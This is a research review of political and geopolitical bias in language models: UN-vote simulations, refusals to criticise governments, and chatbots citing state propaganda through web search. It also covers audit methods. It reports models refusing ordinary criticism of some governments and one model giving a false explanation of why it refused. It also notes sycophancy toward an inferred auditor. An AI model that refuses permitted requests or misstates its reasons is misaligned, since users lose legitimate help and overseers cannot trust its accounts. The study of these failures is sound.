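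The Gulf models, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, differed most from the others. They were relatively negative about people associated with human rights and equality, and relatively positive about people involved in corruption. This may reflect opinions in the region, but bland writing could produce the same result, which is a real possibility because both models are fairly small. Suppose the average score is 0.8 for human rights campaigners and 0.4 for corrupt politicians. A model that described everyone in the same polite tone, and so scored 0.6 for both groups, would seem relatively negative about the campaigners and relatively positive about the politicians.

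Each model also scored its own descriptions, so some of the regional differences may come from how the models score descriptions rather than how they write them. Using one model to score every description would remove this problem. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that the effects may be relatively small on their own but could matter given how many people use these models.

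### American models and American policy

Two experiments by Maxim Chupilkin, both from July 2026, seem to give opposite answers on whether American models favour the United States. In *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), he asked four models to score two technical proposals from 0 to 100: a shared digital platform for customs and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. The text stayed the same except for the supporter, which was the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. In one version of the test the models gave only a number, and in the other they also had to give a short justification. The table shows the average scores, with the number-only version first in each cell.

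| Model | US support | EU support | Chinese support | Russian support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

The three American models preferred proposals with Western support, but they scored American and EU support about equally. This is consistent with a bias against China and Russia and gives no sign of favoring the United States in particular. DeepSeek's scores fit the jurisdiction hypothesis even less well. It scored all four supporters alike when it gave only a number, but when it had to explain its score, it rated Chinese-backed proposals about 13 points below American-backed ones.

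In their justifications, the models typically treated Western support as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a reason to worry about surveillance or hidden motives. Some of this may be sensible, since a country deciding whether to share reports of cyberattacks has good reason to ask who backs the system. Claude Sonnet did mark China and Russia down much more for the cyberattack proposal than for the customs one. But Chupilkin points out that a user who asks about the merits of a policy may not realise that the score also reflects the model's view of its supporter. He ran each combination only ten times, and he tested no supporters outside these two camps, such as India or Brazil.

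In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events together with conflicting national views of them. The models favoured particular countries' accounts. Changing the country labels that identified the participants affected the answers, and simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect.

The other July experiment left out the countries' positions. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the full text of 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted without unanimous agreement between 1946 and 2025. He told the models to judge only the content and not to assume that they represented any country. Each model had to support each resolution, oppose it or abstain, and he compared its votes with those of real governments.

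One way to compare two voters is to count how often they agree, but this treats every resolution as equally informative. Political scientists therefore also estimate each voter's position on a line, using a formula like this:

Z = βθ + ε

Here θ is the voter's position, β measures how strongly a resolution separates voters at the two ends of the line, and ε is random variation. A high enough Z means a vote in favour, a low one a vote against, and a value in between an abstention. The estimated positions are those that best fit all the votes. The unit of distance is one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the voters are.

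| Model | Resolutions supported | Closest permanent Security Council member, 2001–2025 | Distance from the US | Support for resolutions that the US opposed and China and Russia supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | Russia (0.248) | 2.411 | 96.1% |
| Gemini | 88.5% | Russia (0.144) | 2.269 | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | Russia (0.182) | 2.005 | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | France (0.408) | 1.459 | 36.1% |

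All four models were further from the United States than from any other permanent member. On the simpler measure of agreement, the three American models were closest to China rather than Russia, and still furthest from the United States. DeepSeek was closest to France on both measures, and it agreed with China less than with any other permanent member.

Both results can be right because the experiments measure different things. The first measures how far a model trusts a named supporter, while the second measures whether it approves of a text when it isn't told how any government voted. A model can distrust the Russian government and still support a resolution on the right to food that Russia also supported. That resolution passed 187 to 2, with the United States voting against it. Governments vote on a whole resolution, including its provisions on trade, funding and legal obligations, but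 a model that has to answer in one word may respond mainly to the stated aims.

The closeness to Russia and China also depends on which resolutions the models voted on. Every resolution in the set had passed, and China had supported 84.8% of them. A model that always voted in favour would therefore agree with China about 85% of the time, even if its votes had nothing to do with Chinese policy. GPT-5 voted in favour almost every time, and its support was nearly as high for the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported as for the whole set. Claude Sonnet supported 65% of those 2,104 resolutions but about 86% of the rest, so it did lean somewhat towards American votes. DeepSeek opposed 44.8% of all the resolutions, and its apparent closeness to France may have more to do with how often it voted no than with any support for French policy.

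In 2019 the United States recognised Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights, which most other governments consider occupied Syrian territory. The United States opposed a 2024 resolution on natural resources in the "occupied Syrian Golan" and the Palestinian territories, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini all voted for it. DeepSeek abstained, although China voted in favour. The resolution also covered other matters, so these votes do not show what the models would say if a user asked who owns the Golan Heights. Asking American models directly about positions that the United States holds almost alone would be a good test of whether they follow their government.

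DeepSeek's votes are consistent with the evidence that it repeats Chinese state positions. China's content rules focus on subjects such as Taiwan and the Communist Party, and most UN resolutions concern neither. A company can train a model to follow the official line on those subjects without training it to match China's positions on arms control or rural development.

### Refusing to criticise foreign governments

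A model can also adopt the restrictions of a government that has no authority over its developer. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of whether ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI refused to criticise governments. The test covered five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

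For each place, the researchers asked about a named leader, a high office such as the presidency, a governing institution, and the government as a whole. Of their seven requests, two were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for yes-or-no opinions, and two were for material that justified or joked about violence. They made every request five times, in English and from Australia, and turned off the optional filters of the Google and Microsoft services that ran the models. Excluding technical failures, they collected 13,524 responses.

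Refusal rates for criticism average 14% for places that permit it and 34% for places that restrict it, but they vary widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
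| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The two Gemini models both come from Google but differ by 30 percentage points, so neither American law nor a fixed company policy can explain the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles, but none criticising Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. Yet its refusal to criticise Turkey's president included the claim that it applied the same rule to politicians from every country. A model's explanation of its refusal is therefore poor evidence of the real reason.

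Refusing to criticise a government is also different from favouring it. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on whether to support the authorities in a restrictive place, its answer was no, usually on human rights grounds. Across all the models, answers were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places than elsewhere, but they tended to mention the danger to protesters and seldom praised the government. The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places. They refused nearly all requests about violence, wherever the target was.

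The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. The models may have learned from text in which criticism of these governments is rare. Post-training meant to protect people from harm may also have made them cautious about protests in dangerous places, or a company could have added restrictions deliberately. Osmonbekov asked four of the companies about the results. Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply.

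Some of the results suggest that speech laws are only part of the explanation. Taiwan protects political speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, largely because of the Claude models. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer about him that the researchers requested. The models may be responding to how sensitive a subject seems internationally, which often but not always coincides with restrictive laws. With only five places in each group, the test cannot separate the effect of sensitivity from that of the laws.

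Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, found a similar pattern with different questions. They took prompts sensitive in China, rewrote them for five other countries, and tested seven models, mostly from American companies. The models refused prompts about China or Russia most often and prompts about the United States or France least often. Because a language model rewrote the prompts, however, the versions for different countries may not have been equally provocative.

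### France, Korea, Japan and the remaining gaps

Evidence about other countries' models mostly comes from one or two models per country. Bladon and Bent compared base and finished models, including a French one, Mistral 7B. They measured favourability in log-odds, so a score of +1 means that a model is about 2.7 times as likely to side with a country as against it. After post-training, Mistral scored −1.46 for France in English and +0.45 in French. The English score is unreliable because the model gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers, so the difference is weak evidence that Mistral supports France mainly when it has a French audience. Five of the other six models also had positive scores for France when asked in French, and Google's Gemma scored higher than Mistral, at +0.57.

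The same study provides only limited evidence that Western models support their own governments. The three Western models counted as moving towards their makers' side only because they had become less favourable to China, which does not necessarily mean they had become more favourable to the US or French government. Among the four Chinese models, only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 ended up clearly favouring China, with a score of +2.91. 01.AI's model moved slightly the other way.

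Ukrainian journalists tested a larger group of models with 2,803 English questions about Ukraine. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* reports that Canadian models gave pro-Ukrainian answers 30.8% of the time on average and French models 26.7%. Both countries' governments support Ukraine, but the averages are weak evidence of state influence because the questions also covered subjects such as religion and social norms, on which neither government is likely to have a position.

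The results from East Asia are mixed. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) compares Korean, Japanese, Chinese and American models on disputes between Korea, Japan and China. The Korean model strongly supported Korea's claim to the Dokdo islands, which Japan calls Takeshima, while the Japanese model was split between the two claims. The Korean model also took Korea's side on the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery, but so did the Chinese and American models. The Korean model's agreement with its government on that subject may simply reflect the historical evidence. On the Senkaku islands, which China calls Diaoyu, neither the Chinese nor the Japanese model favoured its own country.

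How the Gulf models Jais and Silma describe political figures shows little about whether either model repeats its government's position on a particular dispute. A better test would be to ask them about subjects on which those governments have made official claims, such as civilian deaths in the war in Yemen, and compare their Arabic answers with those of foreign models.

The lack of Indian models is a larger gap. Buyl, Noels and their colleagues included none, and neither did Chupilkin's two experiments or the Oversight Board's test. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, so researchers could ask Indian, Pakistani and foreign models the same questions about it in English. If the Indian and Pakistani models each supported their own country's claim while the foreign models described both, that would be much stronger evidence for the jurisdiction hypothesis than a difference in how models describe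 politicians.

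## Chatbots that search the web for answers

A model's weights stay the same until its developer trains it again, but a chatbot with web search also uses pages it finds when a user asks a question. Its answer to the same question can therefore change from day to day.

### From a question to a cited answer

A chatbot with web search typically works in five steps:

1. The model decides whether the question needs a search, as questions about recent events usually do.
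2. It writes one or more search queries, which can differ from the user's wording and may be in another language.
3. A search engine returns a list of pages.
4. The system selects some of these pages and adds text from them to the user's question.
5. The model writes its answer from the combined text, or searches again if it needs more.

According to FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), Claude searches the web with Brave, Gemini uses Google's own index, and ChatGPT has used both Bing and Google. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes for a page the search finds: the answer may use the page's content without linking to it, cite it with a link, list the link without using the content, or leave the page out. A user who checks every link can therefore miss a page that influenced the answer.

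Retrieval can override training because the model predicts each word from all the text it has been given. If a retrieved page reports that a president resigned this morning, the model is likely to write "the former president", even if every page in the training data says that person is in office. A false report can displace a correct fact in the same way.

A web search can return the same claims the model learned in training, because the outlets that supplied much of the training text on a subject may also rank highly in search results. Training also affects which queries the model writes, which of two conflicting pages it relies on, and whether it answers. A model trained to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square may refuse even after finding an accurate page.

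The pages a chatbot uses can affect its accuracy more than its command of a language does. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that chatbots answered 79% of questions about recent Hindi-language news correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for news from other regions. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they often relied on English pages that gave different details from the Hindi originals.

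The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that campaigns on national security, cites an estimate that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. State media is usually free to read and open to crawlers. In late 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and told them to cite their sources. In 57% of the answers, they cited at least one outlet that FDD considers state-aligned.

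That figure depends heavily on Al Jazeera, the most cited of these outlets, which the Qatari government funds. Other researchers also classify it as state-controlled, but it is very different from a fake news site. Citing an outlet is also different from repeating its claims, and FDD found that the answers were often more balanced than the pages they linked to.

### Data voids

When a question falls into a data void, where few reliable pages exist, a chatbot will usually write an answer from whatever its search returns. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and claimed he had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainian forces. Before then, searches for the name had found only an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that several chatbots repeated the story as fact. McKenzie Sadeghi works for NewsGuard,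 which rates the reliability of news sites and sells AI developers data for countering false claims, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

Inventing a story also creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has written about the made-up event yet. Journalists or fact-checkers may fill the void when they respond to the story. Real events can also create a data void in the hours before reliable reports appear.

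When a search returns only unfamiliar sites, a reader may notice this on an ordinary results page, but a chatbot can turn the same links into a confident paragraph. When Guerra and colleagues placed pages on subjects with little reliable coverage, the material appeared in 31% of answers, and only about a quarter of the answers that used or cited it carried a warning. In July 2026, Euronews reported that a model from the French company Mistral had supported a claim about President Zelensky's cryptocurrency ventures. Its source was an alleged investigation by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Wagner mercenary group.

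### False stories from Russia, China and Iran

The largest recent comparison of chatbots with ordinary search engines gave fairly encouraging results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. They wrote two English questions about each story, a neutral one about whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had.

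NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three display above their results. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots and Google's summary pointed out the false premise.

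On average, the chatbots rebutted the false stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a rebuttal only if it challenged the story at the start, assessed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so the remaining quarter included muddled answers as well as complete failures. For example, Meta AI wrongly attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

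NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures. A chatbot failed if nothing in its answer challenged the story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often. The comparison probably understates their advantage, because a search engine could pass with a single good link even if most users would have clicked on a bad one.

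The AI summaries did worse than either. They rebutted the stories more than half the time overall, but failed completely more often than ordinary search results. Google's summaries usually rebutted the story, while Bing's usually did not. Bing's result comes from fewer than 15 summaries, because it showed one for fewer than half the questions.

In most cases, the AI tools cited state media about as often as it appeared in ordinary search results. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to rebut a story than when it succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude, but a question with few good sources would also lead it to cite bad ones and answer badly.

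Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. The test also used only stories that NewsGuard had already investigated. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Chatbots may therefore do worse on false stories that no fact-checker has noticed. Because every story came from Russia, China, Iran or their supporters, the test can't show whether the chatbots would be as likely to reject a false story from the American or Ukrainian government.

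### The same claims in English and Mandarin

NPR's questions were all in English. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), published in July 2026, describes NewsGuard's test of 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin. The test covered ten false pro-China claims, five about Taiwan and five about the West. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their Mandarin answers and 24% of their English ones. These figures cover one neutral and one leading question per claim, and exclude a third type of prompt written to elicit misinformation.

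Each of the 11 chatbots answered 20 questions in each language, for a total of 220 answers per language. The overall gap is about 20 answers out of 220, but the results for individual chatbots are much less certain. Meta's rate rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly worse in English.

One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot replied that there was no credible evidence of this when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Mandarin answers also cited the Chinese-language sites of the Russian state outlet Sputnik nine times, while the English answers never cited Sputnik.

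| Subject of the claim | Repeated in English | Repeated in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

The Mandarin figures in the table average about 32%, slightly below the overall figure of 33%. NewsGuard suggests that the chatbots did worst on Taiwan because foreign outlets seldom cover its local news, which leaves Chinese state media to supply the coverage. The smaller language gap for Taiwan supports this, because asking in English helps less if English pages on the subject are scarce too.

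NewsGuard attributes the overall gap to differences in the sources and systems that the chatbots use in each language. The citations support this, but training probably contributes too, because models give answers more favourable to China in Chinese even when they don't search the web. Researchers could separate the effects of search and training by repeating the questions with web search turned off.

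The developer's country made little difference. DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot, had the worst combined result, repeating false claims in 40% of its answers. Mistral and the American chatbot You.com each did so in 38%, one fewer answer out of 40.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that copy and translate material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. Viginum, a French government agency, traced the network to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By one estimate, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its main English sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. Researchers therefore suspected it of LLM grooming, their term for flooding the web with text so that language models will learn or retrieve it.

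NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) made the network famous. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and collected 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of the answers, rebutted them in 48.22%, and gave no useful answer in the rest. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise when asked why Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. The developers of the TildeOpen model later cited the one-third figure when explaining why they had removed the network's sites from their training data.

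Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different result a few weeks later. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each four times per chatbot in each city. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 8% of answers, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

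Both tests used prompts about known falsehoods, but the prompts differed in how strongly they pushed the chatbot towards the false claim. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a "malign" user trying to produce misinformation. If chatbots repeated a claim in 10% of answers to neutral questions, 30% of answers to leading questions and 60% of answers to malign prompts, a test with equal numbers of each would produce a rate of 33%, while a test with only neutral questions would produce a rate of 10%.

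*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) measured this effect for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. Four chatbots answered questions about the war in Ukraine in five European languages. They cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to malicious ones. One neutral question was "What are the main obstacles to peace in the Ukraine-Russia war?" The malicious version was a request for details of how Ukraine and NATO were prolonging the war for profit. Few sources apart from pro-Russian ones would make that claim, so a chatbot that looks for pro-Russian sources is partly doing what the user asked.

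The other difference is how obscure the subject is. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, all 34 answers with Pravda links came from prompts taken from NewsGuard or prompts that matched specific Pravda stories. None came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its links should have appeared across all kinds of prompts. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found few other sources.

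| Test | Answers | Repeated or supported a false claim | Linked to the Pravda network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 34% | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 5% | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | Not measured | Under 1% |

The first two tests differ much less on links than on false claims, so their different prompts cannot explain the whole disagreement. Five of the 13 prompts that Alyukov and colleagues used came from NewsGuard, and these produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim came from those five prompts, the rate for them would be only 13%. NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a false claim with a warning as misinformation, which must have raised its figure. It also tested six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues left out. Publicity may also have helped the chatbots, because fact-checks of NewsGuard's examples gave them better sources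 to find. A writer at the University of Technology Sydney (2025) tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

A later study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), supports the lower estimates. It used software to write questions from samples of news and documented propaganda, so that nobody could hand-pick the most provocative ones. The five models it tested repeated Kremlin arguments and cited propaganda outlets much less often than earlier small tests had suggested. Both were especially rare for ordinary questions about Ukraine. FDD, however, found that chatbots cited Pravda or the Russian news agency TASS for 20% of its neutral questions about the war, although it had told them to cite sources, which may have produced more links than users normally see.

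Sadeghi and the academics agree that chatbots handle well-covered events reliably and are less reliable where coverage is thin. They disagree mainly about how often this affects users and whether anyone is causing it deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda network copies almost everything. But some of the stories it copies are invented, like the one about Jepp Hansen, and an invented story creates a data void without any help from the network. A chatbot can therefore cite Pravda because of a data void even when someone invented the story to deceive people.

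Blocking the Pravda network would probably have a limited effect. When NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same false claims from other Russian sources. In *SWARM* (2026), a collection of 2,183 search results in nine languages, a list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because many of those pages were on mainstream sites.

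### Retrieving state media about disputed territory

Tests of false claims can measure accuracy when someone can check the facts, such as whether Jepp Hansen existed or whether millions of people signed a petition, but not in the same way when the answer depends on a legal or moral standard. NewsGuard's Mandarin test therefore counted propaganda phrases separately from false claims. Phrases such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" appeared in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English ones. These percentages measure how often the chatbots repeated Beijing's position, not whether it is legally correct.

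Figures can differ because they measure different things. FDD criticised ChatGPT for saying that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza while citing pages that gave figures of 70% and 81%. But the 70% referred to "no-go zones" and the 81% included areas under displacement orders, so all three figures could be correct.

Li and colleagues changed which governments' media a model could retrieve to study a question without an agreed answer. Their dataset contains 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, but many are copies of the same page from different dates, and only 58 million are distinct. The dataset can also contain far more articles from one side of a dispute than from the other. In the part on Russia and Ukraine, government-controlled Russian outlets supplied 215,984 English articles and government-controlled Ukrainian outlets supplied 4,066.

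The researchers used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. For each territory, they asked a model in English and in the claimants' languages which country it belonged to, and the model had to choose one of the claimants. Before answering, the model received the state media articles most similar to the question. In some runs, these came only from the country associated with the question's language, so a question in Russian retrieved articles from Russian outlets. In other runs, they came from all the claimants' outlets. The researchers also compared outlets' English articles, which mostly address foreigners, with articles in their own languages.

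They scored the answers in three ways:

- **Agreement with Wikipedia** is 100 if the model's English answer names the same country as Wikipedia, and 0 if it does not. The researchers treat this as a measure of factual accuracy.
- **Consistency** is the percentage of pairs of languages in which the model names the same country. If it names Russia in Russian and English but Ukraine in Ukrainian, one pair out of three agrees, and the score is 33.
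- **Geopolitical bias** compares agreement with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory (C) with the average for the other claimants' languages (N).

bias = (C − N) / N

If answers in the controlling countries' languages agree with Wikipedia 80% of the time and answers in the other languages agree 40% of the time, the bias is (80 − 40)/40, or 100%. Because this is a relative measure, agreement rates of 20% and 10% would give the same score.

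When a model retrieved articles from only one country, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English articles, and the bias score exceeded 100% for two of the four models. The experiment does not show whether this is because the articles written for foreigners are more one-sided or because the models are more easily persuaded in English.

Combining articles from all the claimants' media made every model more consistent across languages and reduced the bias score, whether the articles were in English or the outlets' own languages. It also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, especially when the articles were not in English. In earlier work with Wikipedia articles, some of the same researchers had found that retrieving articles in several languages together gave the most consistent answers, while retrieving them in only one language increased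 bias. Mixing sources therefore helps a model give users in different countries the same answer, but Wikipedia may not support that answer.

Wikipedia is a questionable standard of accuracy here. Retrieving Wikipedia articles usually improved the accuracy score, but a model that has just read Wikipedia will agree with it more often. A model that agrees with Wikipedia less after reading state media may have adopted a claimant's view of sovereignty rather than gotten a fact wrong.

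Real searches also return a mix of state media, independent news and reference works, so the effects in an ordinary chatbot are probably smaller. The four models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are old, and newer ones may be better at evaluating their sources. The models had to name a single owner for each territory, which ruled out answers such as that it was disputed, or that one country governed it while another claimed it.

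## How to audit a model's account of disputed facts

Li and colleagues made models name a single owner for each territory. This is one of many choices in an audit, and some of them can reverse the result. An auditor first has to decide what to measure, then choose questions, fix a reference answer for each, translate the questions, repeat them, score the answers, and compare the scores across languages or developers.

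### Refusal, accuracy, favourability and talking points

The refusal rate is the share of questions that a model declines to answer. Accuracy is the share of its answers that fit the evidence. Favourability is how positively the answers portray a government, and agreement with talking points is how many of a state's official claims the answers repeat. The invented answers below respond to the question "How has poverty in China changed since 1978?" and show how these measures can diverge.

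| Answer | Refusal | Accurate | Favourable to the government | Repeats an official claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss this topic." | Yes | – | – | – |
| "Nearly 800 million people have left extreme poverty." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Nobody in China is poor any more." | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Poverty has hardly fallen." | No | No | No | No |

The World Bank's figure of nearly 800 million is based on a poverty line of $1.90 a day. An answer that gives this figure is accurate and favourable, and it repeats something the Chinese government likes to say. An auditor who treated every talking point as an error would mark this answer wrong and pass the last one, which is false. The third answer goes further than the government, which claims only to have ended absolute poverty by its own definition.

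Official audits have mixed these measures up. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, its parent agency, NIST, published a chart of how far models agreed with Communist Party talking points but labelled it censorship. A model that refused every question would agree with no talking points, so it would look uncensored unless refusals were counted separately. CAISI's earlier finding on DeepSeek, as reported in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), combined party narratives with "inaccurate and misleading" responses in a single figure, which can't show how DeepSeek handled true official claims.

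Refusals also affect the other three measures, because an auditor can score only the answers a model gives. To account for this, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, first estimate how likely a model is to avoid a question, then estimate its political lean from the questions it does answer. The ordinary models they tested often avoided political questions instead of taking a side, and they argue that tests which force an answer overstate bias. They tried this only on GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model, but the method would work for any model.

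### Choosing questions

The main danger at this step is choosing topics that decide the result in advance. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, scored models on seven topics in US–China relations, from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American). The average gap between American and Chinese models was 0.14 on the dominance of the dollar, 0.38 on trade and 1.50 on Taiwan. An auditor who asked only about Taiwan would therefore report a gap about ten times as large as an auditor who asked only about the dollar would. Auditors can guard against this by publishing their rule for choosing topics before the test and reporting each topic separately.

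Questions should also resemble what people ask. *IssueBench* (2025) criticises multiple-choice surveys for having little in common with real use, and builds its prompts from real requests for help with writing. But a sample of real requests will contain few about the Kuril Islands, so an auditor interested in disputes that users rarely ask about has to write some questions as well.

Many audits still make the model pick from fixed options because this is easy to score. A popular example is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale and a social one. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reports that models gave very different answers depending on how the prompt made them choose. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations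 of wording, language and answer format. In a separate English test, they let the models write a free answer before choosing an option, which also changed the results. They also point out that a model answering at random lands in the centre, where it looks moderate. A model that picked Russia or Ukraine at random would likewise look balanced on Crimea.

Fixed answer options can also reveal that the question is a test. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models to describe the person asking them survey questions. In 94% of 353 replies, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. At first, the models answered 70–77% of strongly partisan questions more like Democrats than Republicans. When the prompt described the asker as a conservative Republican, that share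 fell to 14–43%.

A user's nationality seems to matter less than their political party. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) told seven models which country the user came from, then asked about conflicts involving that country. Answers often changed, but the net shift towards the user's side was small and statistically clear in only one model. An audit should still include some prompts that say who is asking, since ordinary users may reveal this in their questions.

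A model may also agree with whatever it reads. To control for this, Guey and colleagues ask each question in both directions. One statement is that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its partner swaps "preserve" and "undermine". A model that agrees with both scores +1 on one and −1 on the other, which averages to zero. Mistral Small and Qwen3.6 Plus were equally sensitive to the direction of the statement, but Mistral averaged +0.05, close to neutral, while Qwen averaged −0.73. Mistral agreed with statements more readily than any other model, so testing in only one direction could have made this habit look like a political position.

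Reversing a question tests a model's consistency only if the reversed version is a real opposite. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis. Someone can believe that both are entitled to their land, so a model that answers yes to both questions is not necessarily inconsistent.

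### Fixing a reference answer

An answer key can wrongly score agreement with one side as accuracy. Before looking at any model's answers, the auditor should decide which questions evidence can settle. For an event or a death toll, the key can give the answer or an acceptable range, with its sources and a date. For a sovereignty dispute, it should list the facts a complete answer contains. For the Kuril Islands, these include that Russia governs them and that Japan claims the southernmost ones. Alali and colleagues instead asked which side was justified, and seven of their nine models chose Japan. This result shows which side the models took, but not whether they had the facts right.

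Abboud and colleagues wrote scenarios about invented violations of international law and gave each one to a model twice, swapping the names of the attacker and the target. The correct legal analysis should be the same both times, so the auditor doesn't need to know what it is. A judge model scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15.

Two long answers always differ somewhat, so as a baseline the researchers measured how much answers changed when they reworded only the prompt's opening sentence. For countries in conflict or political tension, swapping the names added 1.24 points to this baseline. For fictional countries and uncontested pairs such as France and Germany, it added 0.57. The effect related to real disputes was therefore about two-thirds of a point, much less than the raw scores of 2.87 to 4.96.

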